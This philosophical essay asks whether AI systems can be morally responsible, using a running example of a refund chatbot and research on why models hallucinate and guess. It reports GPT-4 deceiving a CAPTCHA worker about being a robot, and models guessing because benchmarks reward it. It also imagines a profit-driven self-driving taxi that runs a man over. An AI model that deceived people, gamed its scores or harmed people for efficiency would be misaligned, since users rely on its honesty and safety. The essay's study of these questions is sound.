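Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, discusses four capacities that philosophers often require of moral agents: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all four without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without subjective experience.

On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not involve any feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she acts on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

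Whether existing AI systems act at all is a separate question. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think current systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. A bacterium continually adjusts itself to survive, whereas an AI system works within objectives its designers set. But a bacterium did not choose its goal either. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium's goal is at least its own continued existence, whereas a refund deadline has no bearing on a chatbot's.

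Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, such as representing one's surroundings, planning, learning from results and working without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light and finds a place to settle on a reef ranks low on this profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. An AI agent asked to buy a cinema ticket ranks higher if it looks up showings and reviews, considers what the user likes and makes the purchase. Most AI agents in 2026 have components for planning, memory and tool use, although people still set most of their goals. The refund chatbot only answers questions, so it ranks low. If the more capable systems of late 2026 are not blameworthy, the reason is probably not that they lack agency in this graded sense.

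Toddlers act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, perhaps in new combinations. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute.

Pain is the hard case for Semler, because it is morally important and only a conscious being can know what it feels like. She replies that a being that had never felt pain could still know that others want to avoid it, how it affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. She argues that this knowledge would be enough for it to work out its obligations. Similarly, a blind person can learn that blue makes people calm, and why.

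Semler notes that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately, though she doesn't commit to saying that they possess them. A good chatbot in late 2026 can usually give a sensible explanation of why it is wrong to mislead a customer. Keshet calls such explanations a product of learned linguistic patterns. His example is a model that says in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves this way too, but they usually feel some pressure to give up one of the claims when someone points out the contradiction. It would therefore help to know how steady a model's moral judgments are.

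### Responding to reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as counting for or against an action, and deciding differently when it changes. In her example, Aleks can take a short path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short path, and take the long one. If the bystander walked away, he should take the short one. Semler argues that a being without feelings could do all this if it had the right beliefs and desires.

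Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that algorithms respond to reasons. She thinks a robot that offered to carry someone's heavy shopping would be following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it differently. That was a fair description of most software in 2021. People now change a chatbot's answers by arguing with it, and the larger problem is that bad arguments sometimes change them too.

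An agent that responds to reasons should change its verdict when the relevant facts change and keep it when they don't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how easily models' moral verdicts shift. It uses 2,939 accounts of everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote each account in 11 ways meant to leave the underlying quarrel unchanged, and the four models being tested gave 129,156 verdicts on who was at fault.

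Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. This was mostly within the range of noise, since the models' verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases even when the text was identical. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. A further test on 1,200 of the accounts varied the format of the task, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by giving no instructions. A model reached the same verdict on an account in all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

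Some of this instability is defensible, because the flips clustered in morally ambiguous cases, and a change of narrator can be a reason to wonder what the story leaves out. The results on format are harder to defend, because asking for the explanation first gives no new reason to blame anyone. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement. When the models answered freely, another model sorted their replies into five categories, and human annotators doing the same task agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

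The study also found some evidence that the models respond to reasons. When the narrator admitted to having reacted the same way before, the models blamed him more, as a sensible judge might. But they also blamed him more when he reported that most people thought he had overreacted, which is weaker evidence of fault.

The four models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Much stronger systems have since replaced them, so the percentages don't tell us how steady a model is in late 2026. It is also unclear how much steadiness responsibility requires. People's moral verdicts shift with how a story is told too, and we don't usually conclude from this that they aren't responsible for what they do.

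### Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Véliz thinks that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. An algorithm's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. She illustrates her view with "zombies", which in philosophy of mind are imaginary exact physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. Her moral zombies give to charity, betray their friends and cry at sad films, but they feel neither sympathy nor guilt. She thinks we can imagine such creatures but cannot coherently regard them as moral agents. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, and it moves, it is doubtful that it moved for that reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz does not require experience of every kind of pain, because someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

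Semler uses the same creature to argue the opposite. Her zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and may offer to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of what being harmed feels like, and she doesn't see why that should stop us from holding it responsible. She borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding as a set of abilities. These abilities, none of which obviously requires feeling, include following an explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it in one's own words and applying it to similar cases.

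Semler also doubts that a little experience of pleasure and pain explains as much as Véliz thinks. Somebody who has been sad should not claim on that basis to understand another person's depression, and we can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what its suffering is like. But everyone in these examples is conscious, as Semler admits, so the examples cannot show that a being with no feelings would understand. She calls her claim "to some extent, speculative" but says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to her opponents.

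The case of psychopaths doesn't settle the dispute either. Véliz cites them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not make a moral agent. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor self-governance. Either way, psychopaths are conscious, so they are an imperfect guide to beings that feel nothing.

Véliz's point about caring seems harder to answer than her point about knowledge. Semler replies that a being could want others to be well off without feeling anything, which is right if a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. A chess program might want to win in that sense, but it would be strange to say that winning mattered to it. Semler grants that her argument will not convince people who think emotion is central to responsibility. On Shoemaker's theory, for instance, a zombie could not be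 accountable, because it cannot feel what it has done to someone, and it might not have a character either, since he ties caring to emotion. A zombie might still be answerable for its judgments.

Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, though they add that very little is understood about it. Lacking consciousness would be enough to excuse the refund chatbot on Véliz's view, but not on Semler's. The chatbot may still be excused on Semler's view, because she does not think that simple chatbots have the capacities she describes.

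### Remorse and punishment

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fit object of punishment or reward, so we would have to be able to punish a responsible machine. He takes punishment to require suffering of a kind that moves us, so docking a military robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it would not by itself be enough. If a victim's relative asked whether the robot had been punished enough, for example, it would not be adequate to reply that it had been unable to play chess online. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, and we would have to mourn its death in battle as we mourn a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

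Véliz agrees that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values it. Unlike Sparrow, Formosa and colleagues think a future system might become a moral agent in a limited sense without being conscious, and so without being a moral patient (a being whose own interests matter morally).

Sparrow's condition may have the relation between blame and punishment backwards. A man who no longer minds anything that happens to him after a brain injury might still know what harms other people and cheat them anyway. It is unclear whether he deserves blame, but the pointlessness of punishing him does not seem to settle the question. People who think punishment is meant to prevent further offences may also deny that it has to involve suffering. They could count retraining as punishment, although it would be odd to say that engineers who corrected the refund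 chatbot had punished it.

Sparrow and Flenady add that blame requires us to be able to conceive of the wrongdoer feeling remorse, and of ourselves feeling remorse if we had blamed the wrongdoer unjustly. They argue that we distinguish remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by facial expression and tone of voice. On their view, we could not make this distinction for something that looks like a filing cabinet, and no amount of behaviour would establish that it was not pretending. They call the details of this argument "properly controversial", since many philosophers see no necessary connection between having feelings and having a particular sort of body.

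People do express remorse in letters, however, and their readers can sometimes tell whether it is sincere. They judge partly by what the writer does next and whether he sacrifices anything. The refund chatbot's apology does very poorly on this test. The chatbot sacrifices nothing, and it may give the next customer the same wrong figure. It might apologise just as readily to a customer who had misread the correct deadline. A future system might remember which customers it had misled and warn them at the expense of its other goals. That system would do much better on this test, though Sparrow and Flenady would still deny that we could know it was sorry.

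### Agents without minds, and companies

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes a less demanding notion of moral agency, which requires neither mental states nor free will. An agent in this sense responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features we choose to describe. In a single conversation, the refund chatbot follows fixed rules and waits for questions. Over a year, if we include its retraining, its rules do change, although the developer changes them.

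Floridi and Sanders define an agent as good if all its actions respect a moral threshold, and evil if any action violates it. This is a severe standard for a system with a million users. Suppose the threshold is never to give a false deadline, and each of a chatbot's answers has an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving one. After a million answers, the chatbot has about a 63% chance of having given at least one false deadline, and so of counting as evil. We could avoid this by setting the threshold as an error rate, but then we would be rating the chatbot's quality, as we do with light bulbs, rather than its morality.

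Floridi and Sanders also separate moral agency from responsibility. As Véliz reports their view, an agent is "accountable" for whatever good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Accountability in this sense is close to what Hart's captain meant when he held the storms responsible for the loss of his ship. Véliz objects that being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions. The disagreement is partly about words. Floridi and Sanders want a way to evaluate systems without examining their mental states. Keshet could accept most of this, since he also thinks we can judge a model's outputs by moral standards.

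Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) challenges Keshet more directly. List compares AI systems with corporations, which are also nonhuman, goal-directed agents, and tentatively suggests that both could be morally responsible under certain conditions. If the travel company had hidden its customers' complaints, the customers would resent the company as well as the manager, even though they don't think a company has feelings of its own. This raises the question of why an AI system would need feelings to be blamed.

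One answer, which Semler discusses, is that a corporation has conscious members, though it is not conscious itself, and they may be what makes it an agent. This is one of her reasons for not relying on the comparison. The members do contribute a good deal, since an employee can be appalled by a complaint and a director can mean the apology he signs. Suppose the travel company's directors replaced all the staff with software, and finally themselves, and the software went on misleading customers. The company could still owe those customers money, but they would probably resent the directors who had set it up. Someone who thinks a company's responsibility lies in its structure would say that nothing important changed when the last director left, and intuitions about such a strange company may be weak evidence.

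Even if List is right about corporations, the refund chatbot is not much like a corporation. A company keeps records, owns money and can commit to acting differently in the future. The comparison gives us more reason to blame the company that runs the chatbot than the chatbot itself.

### Reasoning about right and wrong, and answering for what one did

Keshet and Semler disagree mainly about what a system would need to reason morally. Being able to answer for something is a further matter. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam deciding whether doctors should keep his father alive. Adam installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps easily. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of his mortgage, and Charles follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow thinks that only Adam has behaved foolishly.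 Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, however good the app's reasoning. If Adam comes to regret his decision, he will feel remorse for what he decided, not for what the app worked out.

A human adviser cannot take over Adam's decision either, but she can answer for her advice. To answer for the refund deadline in the same way, the chatbot would have to be able to tell the customer why it said 60. If the customer asks, it will give an explanation, but the model generates that explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, and the explanation may not describe what produced the figure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mention a similar worry, that a model's explanation of a moral verdict may be a rationalisation of the verdict and not its cause.

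People invent reasons for their conduct too, but a clerk who did so would owe the customer an apology for that as well. He would also be the same person who gave her the wrong date, and he could call the other customers he had misled. If Smith is right that all moral responsibility is answerability, the refund chatbot isn't responsible, however well it can discuss ethics. This would be harder to say of a system that remembered its conversations, could accurately report what caused its answers, and could remedy its mistakes. Developers can already give a system memory and the means to remedy mistakes, but getting it to report those causes accurately is much harder.

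## Whether a false answer can show indifference to the truth

We blame the clerk who was too lazy to check the refund deadline because he didn't care enough whether what he told the customer was true. We blame him even though he bears her no ill will. An agent's quality of will is what it cares about or fails to care about. If a chatbot had a quality of will, a false answer could show something bad about it, even if the chatbot could never give its reasons or make amends. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems, existing or soon to exist, do have a quality of will.

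### Two taxi drivers

The argument starts with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He has learned that driving fast pays best, and that obeying the traffic rules usually helps, except when nobody is watching. One night he is driving down a long, narrow lane when he sees a man lying in the road. He can't get past, and stopping or turning back would take time. Since it is dark and his passengers are deep in conversation, nobody will find out what he does, so he runs the man over.

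Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit, and it has learned the same things about speed and rules. It detects a man lying in the road in the same circumstances, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

Travis is ruthless, and his action shows it. Anyone who says this of Travis but not of Tesber must find a relevant difference between them. One suggested difference is that Travis is literally indifferent to the man's life, whereas we call Tesber indifferent only as we might call the weather indifferent. To rebut this, Altehenger and colleagues borrow an account of blame from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, or for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an action if an intrinsic desire for something bad, or the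 lack of an intrinsic desire for something good, explains the action.

The good thing can be anything we have some moral reason to do, such as avoiding killing people, which Tesber doesn't care about. Altehenger and colleagues mention telling the truth as another example, but they don't apply their argument to false statements.

### Whether a machine can want anything

They consider four theories of desire. According to the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as profitable, and this tendency doesn't depend on a more basic one, so on this theory Tesber desires profit intrinsically. They reject the objection that Tesber has no real beliefs because it can't put them into words, since this standard would also deny desires to most animals, to infants and to some adults with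 severe aphasia.

According to a related theory, teleofunctionalism, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. In animals, that function comes from evolution or learning. Most supporters accept that it could also come from a designer. Otherwise they would have to say that an android that behaved and processed information exactly as we do has no desires.

Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory bases desire on learning from reward. Suppose Ella steps forward while dancing with Louis, he steps back, and she smiles. Her smile triggers a learning signal in Louis that strengthens the link between seeing her step forward and stepping back, so he is more likely to do it again. On this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way. Many AI systems learn similarly. If a character in a computer game learns to repeat whatever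 earns a human player's approval, the theory implies that it wants approval.

On the fourth theory, a desire is a disposition to have certain feelings, such as pleasure when one comes to believe that one has got what one wanted. This seems to count against machines having desires, but Altehenger and colleagues point out that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on. Their point is a weak defence of the claim that some systems are blameworthy, because it shows only that we can't rule the claim out. Véliz thinks that algorithms have no desires because they feel nothing, and this defence gives her no reason to change her mind.

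Tesber's lack of a good desire must also explain what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder use a failed harvest to show when an absence can explain something. The crops would have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but the aliens' absence doesn't explain why the crops failed. The absence of rain might explain it, because it could easily have rained. So Tesber's indifference to killing explains its conduct only if Tesber could easily have cared, and would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber could easily have cared, because its engineers might have given it the missing desire or it might have learned it.

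### Toddlers, manipulated agents and mere disapproval

One objection is that the account seems to make toddlers and dogs blameworthy too, since they also have desires but lack moral ones. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents them from having a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, so the absence of that desire does not explain their conduct.

If Travis's ruthlessness was so deeply rooted from birth that he could never easily have cared about anyone, this reply implies that his indifference does not explain what he did. The account would then, awkwardly, excuse him while still blaming a man who might easily have been kinder. The reply also makes Tesber blameworthy partly because an engineer could easily have made it better, which seems more like a reason to blame the engineer, though the account leaves room for blaming both.

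Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people, because other agents engineer their goals. Altehenger and colleagues answer that if neuroscientists had secretly made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and it would be fitting to disapprove of his ruthlessness whatever its source.

This answer works because the argument concerns only attributability. A machine that is blameworthy in this sense merits a low opinion and disapproval, but that doesn't settle whether it should be punished or owes anyone an explanation. The same point is a reply to people who find it absurd to blame a machine at all. In the refund example, the argument could show at most that customers would be right to think badly of the chatbot. It would not give anyone a claim against the chatbot for $200.

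### Error, guessing, bullshit and lying

A false answer need not show indifference to the truth. Suppose the travel company had mistakenly given its chatbot an old policy with a 60-day deadline. If the chatbot then said "60 days", it would be making an honest error, as would a conscientious clerk using the same document.

A guess need not show indifference to the truth, because someone who guesses may care a good deal about being right. The fault is to present a guess as knowledge, and the person guessing can avoid it by saying that it is a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in the autumn.

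In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true as long as it has the effect he wants. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the output of chatbots like ChatGPT is bullshit in at least a "soft" sense, because the systems are built to produce text that looks right, without regard to whether it is. "Hard" bullshit would also require an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to.

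In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a possible example of indifference to the truth. They asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The initials belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain. DeepSeek said "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although those initials don't spell PGGB. But a bad guess could look the same, so the words alone can't show whether the answer was bullshit.

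To lie, a speaker must represent the truth and then say something else. In 2023, OpenAI published an apparent case from a test in which its model GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

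Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that current AI systems can neither lie nor carelessly talk nonsense. Both would require an internal state, a motivation and a model of the other person's mind, whereas, on his account, an AI system outputs exactly what its architecture and data determine. He concludes that any complaint should go to the organisation that operates the system. The point about architecture would also imply that people cannot lie, since a liar's words presumably depend on his brain in a similar way. Experiments can test whether models have relevant internal states, and Marks and Tegmark's work on patterns that track truth suggests that some do. Rehak's point about motivation is harder to test, because the answer depends on which theory of desire is correct.

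### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. They prove that the first, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce errors even if all the text were true. A model rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because the text mentions it many times. But a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all, and it follows no pattern that the model could learn.

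The proof links answering questions to the task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. We then test this rule on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate in answering ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

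Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's output passes the 1/E threshold and how often genuine text does.

Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and ignore the option of saying "I don't know". The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and no date passes it. The rule rejects every date, including the true one, so it is wrong on half of the test mixture. V is 1 and δ is 0, so the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

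The same approach gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The rule applies only to well-calibrated models. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala had no notion of truth beyond the training documents. A fact was any statement that the source of those documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. The framework seems a fair description of the first stage of training.

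In the second stage, developers could teach the model to admit ignorance. According to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and know the answers to the same 700. One admits ignorance on the remaining 300 and scores 700. The other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, and scores about 730. It ranks higher despite giving about 270 false answers. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

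OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows the same effect in real models. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini was right 24% of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time and declined to answer 1% of the time, while the newer model was wrong 26% of the time and declined 52%.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores 0, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This beats declining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, which reverses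 their order, although both would score higher by declining every question.

The right penalty depends on what is at stake. In the refund example, each wrong answer costs customers $4 on average. Suppose a right answer is worth 25 cents, because it saves the customer from looking up the terms. A wrong answer then costs customers 16 times what a right one saves them, so the threshold is 16/17, or about 94%. The chatbot is right only 90% of the time, so it should send customers to the written terms instead.

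Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how errors would be scored. The models declined more questions when the penalty for errors was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered only partly. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, gives wrong answers to 10 and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50%, although it gave wrong answers to only a tenth of the questions.

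Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, had the lowest rates, at 4% each. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate, since LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller, came next at 8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much higher rate, 51%, at the setting that lets it do the most computing before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured that rate in September, the month before it revised the test.

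The measure counts confident mistakes the same as guesses, so its figures are best read as upper limits on guessing. They also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, and later the same day at 2%. OpenAI presumably used a different definition, easier questions, or both.

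Developers can change the rate greatly. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% was down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points with the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

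The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking and gives a low hallucination rate another 5%. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guessed at all the others instead of declining to answer, it would gain 0.2 points out of 100 for accuracy and lose 5 for hallucination.

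### Whether models know when they are wrong

If models usually represented their false answers as false, those answers would be lies. There is some evidence that models have information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Saurav Kadavath and others which found that a model's internal activity, and its replies to questions about its own answers, help predict whether those answers are right. They also reproduce a graph of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, which matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

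The 2026 experiment offers further evidence. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice, independently, and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model declined to answer. According to the paper's scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This suggests that GPT-5 would not have repeated many of its wrong answers.

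Giving three different birthdays for the same person is more like guessing than lying. A liar knows the truth and can usually stick to his story, but the model doesn't seem to have settled on any date. Still, the models had some access to signs that they lacked the answer, and by default they answered anyway. This doesn't rule out lying in particular cases. In the CAPTCHA test, GPT-4 wrote down the truth before it told the worker something else.

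### Whose indifference it is

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire, if guessing counts as a failure to care about the truth, whose failure it is depends on what the training rewarded. A model that earns a point for each right answer and nothing for anything else would come to want to be right, so it wouldn't be a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. But its training, like an exam, would have treated misleading someone as no worse than admitting ignorance, so it would have no desire to avoid misleading people. Developers use both this kind of training and training on human ratings. The second is more worrying, because a model that wanted approval would have a reason to be accurate only where the raters could spot a mistake, which is much closer to bullshit.

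A model's lack of a desire not to mislead would also pass the test that the aliens fail. The large changes between successive models suggest that a model that guesses could easily have been made to guess less. The stated penalties also reduced guessing in the four models in 2026, without any retraining.

However, the theory faces a problem with chatbots. Louis's learning system is still at work while he dances, and Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber learns from rewards too. A typical chatbot stops learning from rewards before it reaches the public, because the rewards were part of a procedure that the developer has ended. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the chatbot that customers use may therefore want nothing. It would then lack a desire not to mislead, as a watch does, but their principle requires the lack of a good desire to make sense of the conduct in light of what the agent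 does want.

A defender could appeal to the functionalist theory, which doesn't require continued learning. But it does require the chatbot to represent its answer as a way of achieving something, and it isn't clear that a chatbot that only answers questions does so. An AI agent that plans its actions, has been told the consequences of a mistake, and hides its doubts to finish a task would be a much better candidate, and its guess could show indifference of its own, at least in the attributability sense.

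It is much clearer that developers could be indifferent, because the people who work for them decide what training rewards, see the measured rates and choose when to release a model. But a high rate doesn't prove that they don't care. A developer may believe that users prefer a best guess, or may have tried to reduce guessing and only partly succeeded. OpenAI explained the problem publicly in September 2025 and said that errors are worse than admissions of ignorance. The fall from 92% to 51% suggests that it was doing something about the problem.

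The developer's indifference would not excuse the system. A pupil whose teacher trained him to bluff may show his own indifference to the truth when he bluffs, but only because he can care about things. The evidence that an ordinary chatbot can care about things is weak, so its tendency to guess is better evidence about its developer's priorities than about its own.

The refund chatbot's false answer may have been more like a slip of the tongue than a guess. A person who was 90% sure that the deadline was 30 days, and wanted to be right, would say "30" every time. The chatbot said "60" to one customer in ten only because the software picks at random. If the software had always picked the most probable answer, nobody who asked the question in those words would have heard the wrong deadline. Somebody at one of the two firms, not the chatbot, set the software to pick at random or left that setting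 as it was.

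## Whether one error repeated to many people is one wrong or many

If one clerk had wrongly told 100,000 customers that they had 60 days to request a refund, one person would be to blame for 100,000 false statements. The refund chatbot also gave the wrong deadline in 100,000 conversations, but it is less clear that a single speaker made all of those statements. "The chatbot" could mean the trained model, a copy of the model running on some machine, or whatever took part in a single conversation. It could also mean the character the model plays, or a product that keeps its name when the developer replaces the model inside it.

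### What could bear the blame

David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) asks which of these things a person is talking to, without assuming that any of them has a mind. Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something with that belief, and he accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map passes this test. His answer may therefore tell us which of these things to consider blaming, but it can't show that any of them deserves blame.

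*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the model itself. A model is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. If we blamed the model for the refund errors anyway, there would be one culprit and arguably one fault, that of giving "60" a probability of 0.1. The 100,000 false answers would be effects of that fault, like the copies of a misprinted timetable.

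Blaming each running copy has odder results. If the developer spreads the conversations over 50 groups of processors, each group gives about 2,000 of the wrong answers. But one group may work on many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. The number of culprits would depend on how the developer shared out the work that week, which seems irrelevant to blame.

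Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of running copies in which each takes over the conversation history from the one before. If each customer had one conversation, 100,000 threads gave the wrong deadline, to one customer each. No thread had access to the others.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) doubts that a thread is one continuing thing. If the software alternated between two different models, with each writing one fragment of text at a time, Congdon would expect the answer to read just as coherently. So a coherent conversation is poor evidence that one continuing thing produced it. Jonathan Birch goes further and calls the continuing speaker an illusion, because he thinks that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. If Birch is right, whatever produced the figure "60" existed for a fraction of a second, so no customer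 could have complained to it.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the transcript is only a small part of what connects the steps. A model stores intermediate results as it processes each fragment of text and uses them to process every later fragment. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the 101st fragment has 64,000 such links to the hundred before it. They think this favours a "virtual instance", one model's part in one conversation, over a thread, which can pass from one model to another.

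The difference would matter if the software switched models halfway through a chat. Suppose one model told the customer she had 60 days, and a second took over and apologised. On Chalmers's view, the thing that made the mistake is apologising for it, while on the virtual instance view, something else has read the transcript and is apologising on its behalf. On both views, the customer's conversation is unconnected to the other 99,999.

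The remaining candidate within a single version of the product is the character, Keeling and Street's (2026) word for the person-like things that models simulate. Characters at least seem to have stable dispositions. Suppose the travel company had its chatbot play a cheerful agent called Ava. Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways of counting her: there could be one Ava, who appears wherever this model plays the part, or a new Ava in every conversation. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) allows that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still count separately as possible subjects of welfare. The same seems right for blame, since two clerks with identical careless habits are not guilty of each other's mistakes. Ava's character does not explain the wrong deadline, though there would be a better case for blaming the character if the chatbot flattered every customer.

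Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single way of counting may be right for every purpose. The features relevant to blame belong to different candidates. The model has the flaw that explains the error, but the thread addressed the customer, and neither keeps a record of whom it misled. A human clerk has the flaw, speaks to the customer and can remember her afterwards, so we rarely have to ask which of these features matters most.

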